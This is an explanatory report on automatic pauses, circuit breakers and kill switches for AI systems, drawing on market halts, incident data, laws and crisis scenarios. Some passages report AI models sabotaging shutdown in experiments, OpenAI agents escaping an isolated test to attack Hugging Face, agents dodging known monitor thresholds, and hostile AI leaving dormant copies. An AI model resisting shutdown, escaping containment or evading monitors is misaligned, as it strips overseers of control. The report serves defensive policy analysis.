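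Fear of blame can deter people from stopping a system when they should. Suppose that disconnecting a trading system costs $1 million in lost business, and that leaving it connected has a one in ten chance of losing $50 million. The expected loss from leaving it connected is $5 million, so the firm should disconnect it. But nine times out of ten, the employee who does so will seem to have wasted $1 million. A firm can remove some of this fear by deciding beforehand when staff should disconnect a system and by defending those who follow the rule. Knight's technicians had no such guidance, according to the SEC.

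People may also assume that someone else will act. This may not fully explain the escalator accident near Boston, where no rider pressed the stop button to free a trapped man. Perez reports that two riders pulled at the man briefly before moving on, so at least some were willing to help. Perez also cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts.

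The riders may not have thought of the button or realised how much danger the man was in. An employee finally stopped the escalator at 5:21 a.m., and the man died ten days later. The button was already marked as the law required, so signs alone could not be relied on here. Assigning a particular employee to watch the escalators and stop them would depend less on what passers-by notice.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

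American share prices opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015 after a sell-off in Asia. The single-stock pauses introduced after the flash crash of 2010 tripped 1,278 times, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, counted 302 exchange-traded funds that paused at least once, or 19 percent of those trading.

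The market-wide breaker did not trip, partly because its trigger used old prices. The NYSE opened many of its stocks late, as it had in 1987. Five minutes after trading began, it had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 stocks, and the official index used Friday's closing prices for the rest. The index never showed a fall of more than 5.2 percent. Based on live prices, shares in the largest S&P 500 fund had fallen 8 percent, enough to pass the 7 percent threshold, according to SEC staff findings reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

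The late openings also caused trouble for funds. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy the fund when it is cheaper than the shares inside it. To do this, they need current prices for those shares, as SEC chair Mary Jo White explained in a speech reported in Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016).

If half of a fund's holdings are paused or have not opened, traders may be unable to tell whether the fund is worth $95 or $80, and a cautious one may offer only $75. On 24 August, the number of fund shares on offer near the best prices dropped by more than 90 percent in the opening minutes. Gerig and Murphy found that the funds with the largest falls in available orders were five times more likely to pause than those with the smallest. Funds with the largest surges in trading were seven times more likely to pause.

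Reopenings often failed, even though the pause should have given buyers time to return. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, by ICI, the trade body for American investment funds, reports that some securities halted again within a minute of reopening. Exchanges set reopening prices differently. NYSE Arca, where many funds are listed, held an auction but kept its price within a "collar", a fixed range around the last price. Some exchanges kept customers' orders during a pause, while others sent them back to brokers.

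If the main exchange had not reopened a security after ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading it, according to NYSE's *Amendment 12 Overview*. Trading then resumed without the auction that was supposed to bring buyers and sellers together.

WisdomTree's *ETFs* (2016) points out that pauses also interrupted the recovery, since rising prices tripped them as well as falling ones. A fund worth $100 might reopen at $80 because few buyers have returned. With a 5 percent band, it can rise only to $84 before it risks another pause. If each auction reopens it at the previous limit, the fund pauses at $84.00, $88.20, $92.61 and $97.24 on its way back to $100. The four pauses needed to correct one bad auction would last at least 20 minutes in total.

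#### Repairs to the reopening

In January 2017 the SEC approved a common procedure for reopening stocks, set out in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017). A pause now lasts until the stock's main exchange reopens it, even if that takes more than ten minutes, and nobody may resume trading without price bands. If a technical fault stops the main exchange from reopening the stock, others can resume trading after at least ten minutes, with bands three times as wide for the first 30 seconds.

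The SEC also approved new auction rules for NYSE Arca (Federal Register, 2017). If there are too many sellers at the lowest price the collar allows, the exchange extends the pause and lowers that limit so the auction can move towards a price that attracts buyers. It widens the collar only on the side with unmatched orders. A later amendment requires publication of the collars and the number of extensions so traders can follow the process (Federal Register, 2017).

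These changes replaced a fixed timer with a condition for restarting, which deals directly with what went wrong, but investors may have to wait longer to sell. The exchanges expected fewer repeated pauses, but that expectation isn't evidence that the changes work, and crashes differ too much for a simple comparison.

### False trips against missed trips

Uber delayed braking to avoid false alarms, and Citigroup raised a threshold because prices had become more volatile. Both had reason to do so, because a safeguard that trips too often is expensive and people stop taking it seriously. Lowering a threshold catches more real faults but also causes more false trips.

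Return to the company whose AI agent pays its bills. Suppose that over 1,000 working days, or about four years, the agent has five serious faults. Each costs $150,000 if the breaker misses it, and each false trip costs $2,000 in late fees and staff time. The company compares two thresholds for the money leaving its account:

| | $100,000 an hour | $200,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults caught | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
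| False trips | 20 | 2 |
| Cost of missed faults | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| Cost of false trips | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Total cost | $190,000 | $454,000 |

The lower threshold is much cheaper, even though 20 of its 24 trips are false. More generally, if a false trip costs *F*, a missed fault costs *M* and the probability of a real fault is *p*, pausing is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). Here that ratio is about 1.3 percent, so the company should pause the agent even when it is almost sure that nothing is wrong.

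This calculation assumes that staff investigate every trip. After a run of false ones, they may start pressing "resume" without checking. If they dismiss two of the four real faults this way, the lower threshold costs $490,000, more than the higher one. A false trip can also cause harm directly, such as when a car brakes hard for no reason and causes a crash. In a market, a low threshold can add to selling through the magnet effect.

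The company can sometimes use both thresholds, slowing payments at $100,000 an hour and stopping them only at $200,000. If a needless slowdown costs $200 and slowing the agent cuts the loss from a fault to $30,000, the total would be about $218,000, slightly more than with the lower threshold and perfectly attentive staff. But staff would face only four full stops in four years, two of them for real faults, and would have good reason to investigate each one.

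## What means of pausing AI systems exist, and who may use them?

The payment agent's circuit breaker works because the bank can refuse payments whatever the agent does. People can also stop an AI agent in several other places, but different organisations control them, and stopping the agent in one place may leave work running in another.

### Places to stop an agent

An AI agent has two main parts: a model that writes instructions, such as "pay invoice 212", and an ordinary computer program that carries them out. The model cannot move money by itself, so, as Perez points out, conventional measures such as closing an account can stop the agent's actions, whatever the model writes.

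The two parts often run on different firms' computers. The company might rent a server for the program from a cloud provider, while an AI developer runs the model in a data centre elsewhere. This table applies Perez's list of stopping points to the company's agent:

| Place | What stops | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions, such as the key to the bank account | New payments | Anything the agent does through other accounts | The company or its bank |
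| Tools, the agent's links to other software | Actions through that tool | The program may retry or find another route | The company |
| Model service | New instructions | The program carries out instructions it already has | The AI developer |
| Cloud account | The program | A copy may start on another server | The company or the cloud provider |
| Data centre | Everything running on its processors | Programs in other data centres | The operator or the electricity supplier |

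Suppose the finance office learns at 10:00 that the agent has gone wrong, and asks the AI developer to cut off the model. The program already has instructions for twelve payments, so it sends them anyway. If staff cancel the agent's bank key instead, the payments stop, but the agent can still email suppliers and promise them money.

The order of the steps also matters, because cutting the power first could destroy the logs that show what the agent did. It would be safer to cancel the bank key, save the logs and then shut down the program.

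A stop at any of these places cannot recall a payment that has already left. If the bank had to hold every payment to a new account for an hour, a stop during that hour could still block it, though honest suppliers would wait an hour longer for their first payment.

Perez also reviews proposals to build a control into the processors that run AI models. A chip would work only while it had a valid licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew at intervals. If nobody renewed the licence, the chip would stop by default. Someone would still have to decide whether to renew it, and with a weekly licence a faulty system could run for up to seven days before the chip stopped.

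Telling an agent to stop is less reliable. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the order to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to outrank a user's messages. These tests were stylised, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16 percent.

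Agents can also obey too readily. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. A stop control therefore needs a way to check who is using it, and that check should not involve the agent.

### Who can reach the controls

A company that runs all the agents in a system can, in principle, stop the whole system on its own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, calls this arrangement singular governance and describes two harder cases. In federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In an open environment, such as the public internet, agents interact without a central authority.

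Suppose the company's agent buys office supplies from other firms' agents. If they trade on a shared marketplace, its operator could suspend all of them if the marketplace's rules allowed it. If the agents deal with one another directly over the internet, the company can withdraw only its own agent. A problem that needs only two agents to sustain it can then continue among the others.

Voluntary cooperation can fill some of this gap. After the Conficker worm began spreading between computers in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage website names worked together to contain it. Perez quotes one participant as saying that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Such a group can prepare responses over weeks, but it would be much less useful in an emergency that lasted minutes, unless its members had agreed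 beforehand on what each would switch off.

### Circuit breakers for groups of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes building the controls into the marketplace. Agents would trade in a partly closed environment, where the operator could watch every connection to the outside world. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Circuit breakers would respond to measurements such as:

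- a rapid rise in transactions between agents
- one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources
- the rate at which agents create new tools
- general indicators of volatility and systemic risk.

These measurements would trigger the proposal's tiered responses, which range from higher transaction costs for particular agents or parts of the market to a pause of all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after the anomaly had been analyzed and, if necessary, contained.

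A separate set of triggers would detect signs of sudden growth in the agents' abilities, such as an agent quickly creating new agents or a jump in success rates on test tasks. The system would then quarantine the agents involved and restrict their resources. In an emergency, it could also switch off risky tools, including those that let agents modify themselves.

*Distributional AGI Safety* also proposes that the operator keep track of every task an agent has passed to others, so that stopping the agent could stop those tasks too. The operator would also hide the details of its monitoring from the agents. This is sensible, because an agent that knew about a threshold of $100,000 an hour could keep its payments at $99,000.

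The proposal does not give numbers for the thresholds, and they would be hard to choose. Transactions between agents might surge because of a runaway loop or a holiday sale. A fixed threshold would go out of date, as the NYSE's did, but under one based on recent activity, a slow build-up of trouble might count as normal.

Gruetzemacher's plan uses circuit breakers for accidents and human-authorised escalation for hostile systems, so it depends on people telling the two apart. They may not be able to in the first minutes of an emergency. It would make sense to let the circuit breaker trip in either case and use the pause to find out which it is, as long as nobody takes the end of visible activity as proof that the danger is over.

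Researchers have tested only pieces of these plans. The Google DeepMind proposal and Gruetzemacher's plan are untested designs. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, automatic halts prevented crashes caused by AI trading agents, but all the agents were in one artificial market that the researchers controlled. Perez cites an experiment on a possible trigger, in which a simple monitor caught about 95 percent of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. An automatic pause could take effect in that time, though a person could rarely respond so quickly. The experiment does not show how the monitor would perform against an agent trying to avoid it.

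### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, for real cases of AI systems being stopped. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer the questions separately for the other 1,400. Perez resolved the models' disagreements using a procedure fixed beforehand and excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

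In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. These are the causes of the other 241 stops:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private body withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government or agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off worked inside the system | 32 |

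The technical cut-offs are the closest to automatic pauses, and they appear in fewer than 3 percent of the incidents. But the database is a poor source of evidence on pauses that worked. Stock exchanges publish every halt, whereas a circuit breaker that trips before anyone is harmed may leave nothing to report to an incident database.

The line between a stop and a later response is also unclear. Perez did not count withdrawals after the harm was complete, such as a shopping mall taking its security robots out of service days after one hit a child, but did count Uber's suspension of its test programme after the fatal crash in Tempe.

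In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an existing one. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but Perez judged that nobody had the legal authority to use the available technology in 506 cases and that the technology did not exist in 126. This split depends heavily on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although no technology can reliably screen out such content in advance.

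The results differ for AI agents, a category that includes self-driving cars and patrol robots and accounts for 120 incidents. Where a stop was missing, the gap was technical in 30 cases and legal in five. Perez concludes that the capacity to stop such systems is often lacking.

But the same figures imply that in another 47 incidents involving agents, a stop was available and nobody used it. A better kill switch would not have helped in those cases, but an automatic pause might have, if its designers had found a suitable trigger.

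These numbers are rough. The two language models agreed in only about 60 percent of incidents on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also checked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, and changed five. The classification by autonomy was the least reliable. Only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, so the data provide very little evidence about an agent that pays bills.

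### Two stops in the summer of 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a version with some safeguards removed, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. The government cited a method of getting around the safeguards.

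Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez reports that the company objected to the order, arguing that people already knew about the method, that other public models had similar abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a clear legal process based on technical facts.

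Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Unlike a trading halt, which ends on a timer, this stop could end only after the specific fault that had led to it was fixed.

All users lost access in the meantime, including Americans whom the order did not cover. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have had time to depend on it. A sudden withdrawal would be far more disruptive if hospitals or banks had built their systems around a model for a year. Withdrawing Mythos 5 was already harmful in June, because it took a defensive tool away from people protecting networks. Anthropic could have avoided some of this harm if it had been able to cut off one group of users without affecting the rest.

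In the second stop, Hugging Face's security staff halted the July intrusion with help from the company's own AI agents. The intrusion began when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them took part in the attack.

Hugging Face did not need anyone's permission, because it was defending its own computers. Any organisation can prepare this kind of stop, but it protects only the organisation that uses it. Hugging Face could shut the agents out, but turning them off was up to OpenAI. Perez adds that the incident revealed another possible stopping point in the channel the agents used to communicate. Closing it might have made the group less effective even if the agents had kept running.

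### What the law allows

Neither of these stops relied on a law written for stopping AI. The government used export controls in June, and Hugging Face used its own defences in July.

Perez compared forty AI laws, technical standards, international agreements and company policies, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Some of these are narrow. California, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label AI-made content, but the system continues to run for everyone else.

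The count makes such requirements look somewhat rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would give seven out of 28. Perez also left out laws on particular activities, such as driving. Officials can already use some of those laws against AI systems, as California did in 2021 when it suspended a company's permit to test driverless cars.

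Only three of the laws reach an AI system that is already running:

| Law | Who may act | When | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | When that person decides to | Interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using a high-risk system | When it has reason to think the system presents a risk | Suspend its use, as the law requires |
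| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | Require an emergency shutdown |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Developers, providers and the responsible authorities | After a serious incident | Suspend or recall the system |

The high-risk category in the EU's AI Act covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it would probably not include an agent that only pays bills. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a stop control that brings the system to a "safe state", but the Act does not define that term. The developer has to build the control, and the organisation using the system has to assign someone to oversee the system. No public authority may operate the control. National authorities can order a company to withdraw a dangerous system from the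 market, and the European Commission can do the same for a general-purpose model, but these procedures take days or longer.

An organisation's duty to suspend a system under Article 26 also depends on what the organisation knows. A bank that uses a credit-scoring system usually cannot inspect the model inside it and relies on the developer's instructions to know what to watch for. The bank may therefore notice a problem only after many customers have complained, and it can then suspend only its own use of the system.

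Korea's law has a better trigger in one respect, because the government does not have to rely on a company's judgment that people are in danger. But it gives the power to the head of every central agency without naming a lead agency, and Perez doubts that this could work in a real emergency. The law also lets the recipient refuse for "good cause", and the government can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. A newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, supports research into building one.

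All of these powers work like kill switches. The laws neither require nor forbid automatic pauses, so a developer could attach an automatic trigger to the stop that Article 14 requires.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no law that specifically lets officials stop a running AI system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would create one. It would apply to AI systems that used more than $100 million worth of computing power in development, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

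These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider a graduated set of measures. The mildest are slowing the system or limiting its computing power. Others include disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

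The Secretary could order a company to act after a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
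- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last of these is broad enough that an agent cheating on a routine programming task could arguably meet it. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, so a minor incident should not lead to a shutdown, but companies might have to report many such incidents.

#### An order, not an automatic pause

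The bill relies on the judgment of the Secretary, who must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident has occurred. The company has up to 15 days to report an incident. An official who heard about one sooner could act sooner, but nothing in the bill would stop a system within minutes. Companies could make a pause automatic by connecting their shutdown controls to a measurement, but the bill does not require this.

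After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then verify. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the company received a first reply. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system.

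Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. The larger fine would hurt a company that only just met the revenue threshold of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earned $20 billion a year from its system, or about $55 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to shut it down. The government could also go to court to enforce an order, which would matter more to such a company.

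Developers of open-weight models cannot switch off copies that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

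#### Where the bill stands

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack. The attack gave the bill publicity but did not inspire it, because a draft already existed on 13 July.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress does not, supporters will have to reintroduce it in January.

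The Democrats will then control both chambers, and campaigners hope they will take the bill up. But President Trump said before the elections that he would veto Democratic legislation if his party lost its majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The bill's Republican co-sponsor may help. In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy was planning his own kill switch bill, but there was no timetable at the time for a vote on it or on two other AI bills (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

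### Pacing development

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for a different kind of slowdown. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and setting shared checkpoints for developing new models. Companies would agree not to develop models beyond a certain level of ability until they had met stated conditions. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had called for an international capacity to control the pace of development.

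People set the threshold for a checkpoint beforehand, as they do for a circuit breaker. But a checkpoint controls how quickly companies build more capable models, and it would not stop an agent that is already paying a forger. Evaluators could take weeks to decide, because the model would not be in use and causing harm in the meantime. Slower development might give companies more time to build and test ways of stopping their systems, but they would still have to do that work.

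Perez found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI likewise provide for delaying or withholding a model in some circumstances, but not for halting one that is already running.

A pause in development may be partial. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's highest risk level for hacking. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules, and moved Astra into isolated test environments, where development continued.

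## Could automatic pauses keep an AI-accelerated crisis within human decision time?

An AI-accelerated crisis is an emergency in which AI systems act faster than people can follow and so determine how it unfolds. An automatic pause would probably help most in a crash on a regulated exchange, because the exchange can stop every trader at once and a short closure does little harm. It would help much less in a cyberattack or a war, where an opponent may have no reason to stop. It cannot prevent an irreversible act that is over before any monitor can react.

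### The argument for yes

The argument that pauses could give people enough time has five premises:

1. The danger shows up in a measurement before the harm becomes irreversible.
2. Someone can stop enough of the system.
3. The stopped system has a safe state.
4. People can use the time they gain.
5. No one gains by evading the pause.

If a planner gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance of holding in a future emergency, and the chances are independent, all five will hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The true figure is probably higher, because an operator who can stop a system can often measure it too, but the plan can still easily fail even when each premise is fairly likely to hold.

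#### A warning before the harm

Machines can watch other machines much more closely than people can. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, turn this into a condition that a designer can check: detecting a problem and reacting to it must take less time than the problem takes to do its damage.

In one example, a faulty trading agent is drifting towards its borrowing limit and will reach it in 20 seconds. Monitors that take a reading every tenth of a second need about 35 readings to tell the fault from ordinary noise, so they detect it after about 3.5 seconds. If they took a reading only every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes.

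But a fast monitor doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose every monitor counts how many files a coding agent overwrites, but none records which files. If the agent moves from a scratch copy to the live version of the software and keeps working at the same rate, the count stays the same, and adding more counters would not help. Using five monitors that all read the same activity log would not help either, because anyone who falsifies the log makes all five inaccurate.

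#### Stopping enough of the system

Advanced AI depends on data centres, networks and electricity, as Gruetzemacher points out, and people control all of these. In *AI and financial stability*, a lecture to bank supervisors, Danielsson (2025) names four companies that dominate the supply of AI models and treats this concentration as a risk to the financial system. In an emergency, though, it would mean that fewer companies had to act.

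This advantage may not last. Nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, estimates in the speech *Agents of change* that open models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

How many agents a pause must stop depends on how the problem spreads. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of contagion, a problem dies out if each affected agent passes it to fewer than one other on average. If each compromised agent compromises three more, stopping 60 percent of all agents at random cuts this to 1.2, so the problem keeps growing. Stopping 70 percent cuts it to 0.9, and the problem fades even if the other 30 percent keep running. If a few agents have most of the connections, stopping those first would contain the problem with fewer stops.

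#### A safe state

Many AI agents should be easier to stop safely than a reactor or a train, because most of the payments, purchases and file changes that agents make can wait an hour in a queue. A reactor still produces decay heat after it shuts down, and a stopped train blocks the line.

Danielsson objects that AI systems cannot simply be turned off, because other systems depend on them and a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. This dependence tends to grow, and Danielsson expects firms to hand over more work as long as it saves money, even if their managers promise to keep people involved. If an agent has paid a company's bills for five years, the company may have no staff left who know how to do it.

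The most drastic ways to stop an automated system are themselves dangerous. Gruetzemacher considers shutting down power grids to contain a hostile AI system and warns that this could cut power to life-support equipment.

#### Using the time

A pause needs people's attention only when something has gone wrong, so it demands much less of them than approving every action would. Breeden also thinks that having people approve every action is unlikely to be realistic.

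But the people on duty may never have handled a financial crisis, since Danielsson puts their frequency at one in 43 years. He also warns that an AI system's explanations of its own actions are partial and often misleading. Staff with 15 minutes to decide should therefore start from records of what the system did.

#### Evasion

A trading halt stops everyone on an exchange at once, so no trader is disadvantaged by stopping. In most crises, though, somebody gains by acting first. A pause that people can see coming may even make them act sooner, as in the magnet effect in markets, where traders rush to trade before an expected halt.

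Firms may also neglect their own safeguards. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, firms that can infect one another spend too little on prevention because much of the benefit goes to the others. Regulators can require such safeguards, but not from firms outside their authority.

The analogy with markets would fail if an AI system could resist being stopped, because a trader who dislikes a halt cannot keep the exchange open.

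### A crash driven by AI traders

Financial authorities have warned about this kind of crash for several years. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* advised regulators and exchanges to consider adapting trading halts and margin rules to such crashes. A month later, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that AI could lead firms to trade more alike and depend on the same few suppliers.

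Breeden says the Bank of England is studying whether markets need new safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined in November 2026 what could happen when many agents respond to similar information. Committee member Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents might also collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

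These warnings are about the future. Breeden said in June that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. Small investors may be moving faster. According to Wang and Saxena, AI agents could trade through more than 150,000 accounts at the broker Robinhood by September.

In Danielsson's account, a bank or fund can respond to a bad shock by running, which means selling and calling in its loans, or by staying. If the shock is small, staying and buying cheaply is profitable, and AI systems that do so steady the market. If the shock threatens firms with bankruptcy, the first to sell gets the best price and the last may fail. AI systems can choose and act very quickly, so Danielsson expects a crisis that once took days or weeks to take minutes or hours.

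A trading halt fits most of the five premises. Prices are a public measurement, the exchange can stop all its traders, and a short closure is fairly safe. But if hundreds of agents sold because of the same headline, and nothing has changed when trading resumes, they may all sell again.

During a halt, people can sometimes supply information that changes traders' decisions. In August 2000 a fake press release wiped $2.2 billion off the value of Emulex, a maker of computer equipment, in 16 minutes. Nasdaq halted trading, the company denied the story, and the shares recovered most of their loss that day. The hoax had fooled human traders, and when Wang and Saxena showed the same press release to three AI models, all three also sold everything. A halt gives a company time to publish a denial, which AI agents can then read.

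A crisis may involve no false story to correct. In another of Wang and Saxena's simulations, 400 agents that sold whenever prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 percent, the size of the 2010 crash, to 17.3 percent. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the language model prevented this too. Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, and none describes a halt that works without waiting for the model to respond.

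#### Runs that no exchange can halt

Much of a financial crisis happens outside exchanges. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned on 16 November 2026 that AI agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). People can already move deposits quickly with their phones. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and the bank expected to lose about $100 billion more the next day. An AI agent that checked a bank's health every minute could move a company's money in the middle of the night.

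A bank could freeze withdrawals automatically, but a frozen bank is a much worse safe state than a closed stock exchange. Its customers would be unable to pay wages or rent, and depositors at other banks might rush to withdraw before their own accounts froze.

Danielsson suggests that a central bank commit in advance to step in automatically as soon as prices fall by a set amount, say 10 percent. Traders' AI systems would then have no reason to settle on a strategy that makes money only after a 20 percent fall. Like a circuit breaker, this response has a trigger, but it adds buyers or lenders instead of stopping trade. If the central bank designs it badly, firms may take bigger risks because they expect a rescue.

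### A machine-speed cyberattack

Attackers will not obey a pause, but a pause can still work if it covers only the victim's own systems. A bank, for example, can cut an infected part of its network off from the rest without anyone else's cooperation.

Pausing the AI models themselves is much riskier, because defenders use them too. Breeden notes that AI is finding many flaws that firms need to patch quickly, since attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes.

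Suppose a bank has 600 vulnerable servers. Its AI agents patch ten a minute and would finish in an hour, while its staff can patch ten an hour by hand. Halfway through, the developer of the model behind the agents finds that criminals are using it too, and pauses it for everyone for two hours. The staff patch 20 servers in that time, which leaves 280 exposed. If the criminals can switch to an open model on their own computers, the pause has mainly hurt the bank.

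An attacker could begin by deliberately tripping the pause, sending a surge of suspicious requests to shut down a model that thousands of security teams rely on. The developer would do better to suspend the suspicious accounts and keep the model running for known defenders, although criminals may have stolen a defender's account.

Even local isolation only gives people more time to respond. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI system might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. Before reconnecting the network, the bank therefore has to find out how the intruder got in and what it left behind, which could take days.

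A bank can survive long isolation if its customers have another way to reach their money. Breeden asks whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their main systems from bare machines. One bank could also take over another's basic functions, as a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022 allows. Such preparations create a safe state that does not exist today, but they are expensive, and an attack on many firms at once could disable the bank meant to help.

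### Military escalation

"Flash war" means fighting that starts or spreads because automated weapons react to one another before commanders can intervene. In *Army of None* (2018), a book about autonomous weapons, former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre compared this danger to the flash crash. Regulators responded to the crash by imposing pauses on everyone in the market, but no equivalent authority can impose a pause on warring states.

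Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed drones that return fire automatically. One drone mistakes a collision for an attack and fires. The other side's drones fire back within a second, more drones join in, and both fleets are fighting before either admiral hears about the collision.

There are reasons to doubt that a whole war could unfold this way. Ships and missiles take minutes or hours to cover long distances, drones run out of ammunition, and governments have strong reasons to keep control of escalation. Still, a few minutes of automated fighting could kill enough people to make it politically hard for either government to back down.

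#### Who pauses first?

Each side would be safer if both paused, but a side that pauses alone may suffer heavy losses. This table gives invented figures for the number of ships our side would lose:

| | The other side pauses | The other side fights on |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 0 | 30 |
| We fight on | 5 | 20 |

We lose fewer ships if we make the same choice as the other side, so our best choice depends on how likely we think they are to pause. Let *q* be that probability. Our expected loss is 30(1 − *q*) ships if we pause and 5*q* + 20(1 − *q*) if we fight on, so we should pause only if *q* is greater than two-thirds.

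That kind of trust is hard to establish during a battle. A navy can see whether enemy drones have stopped shooting, but not whether their software has paused or is choosing its next targets.

A better design would reduce the trust that each side needs. Suppose the pause stopped attacks but left missile defences running, so that we would lose 22 ships, not 30, if we alone paused. We should then pause if *q* is greater than two-sevenths, or about 29 percent. But many weapons can both attack and defend, so each side might suspect the other of passing off an attack as defence. And if one side would gain from striking a paused opponent, trust can't make the pause stable, because that side will be tempted to fight on even if it is sure the other will stop.

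#### The talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help after a pause had begun, since each government could explain what its weapons had done. But it would be too slow to start the pause, because even a well-rehearsed call takes longer than an exchange of fire between drones.

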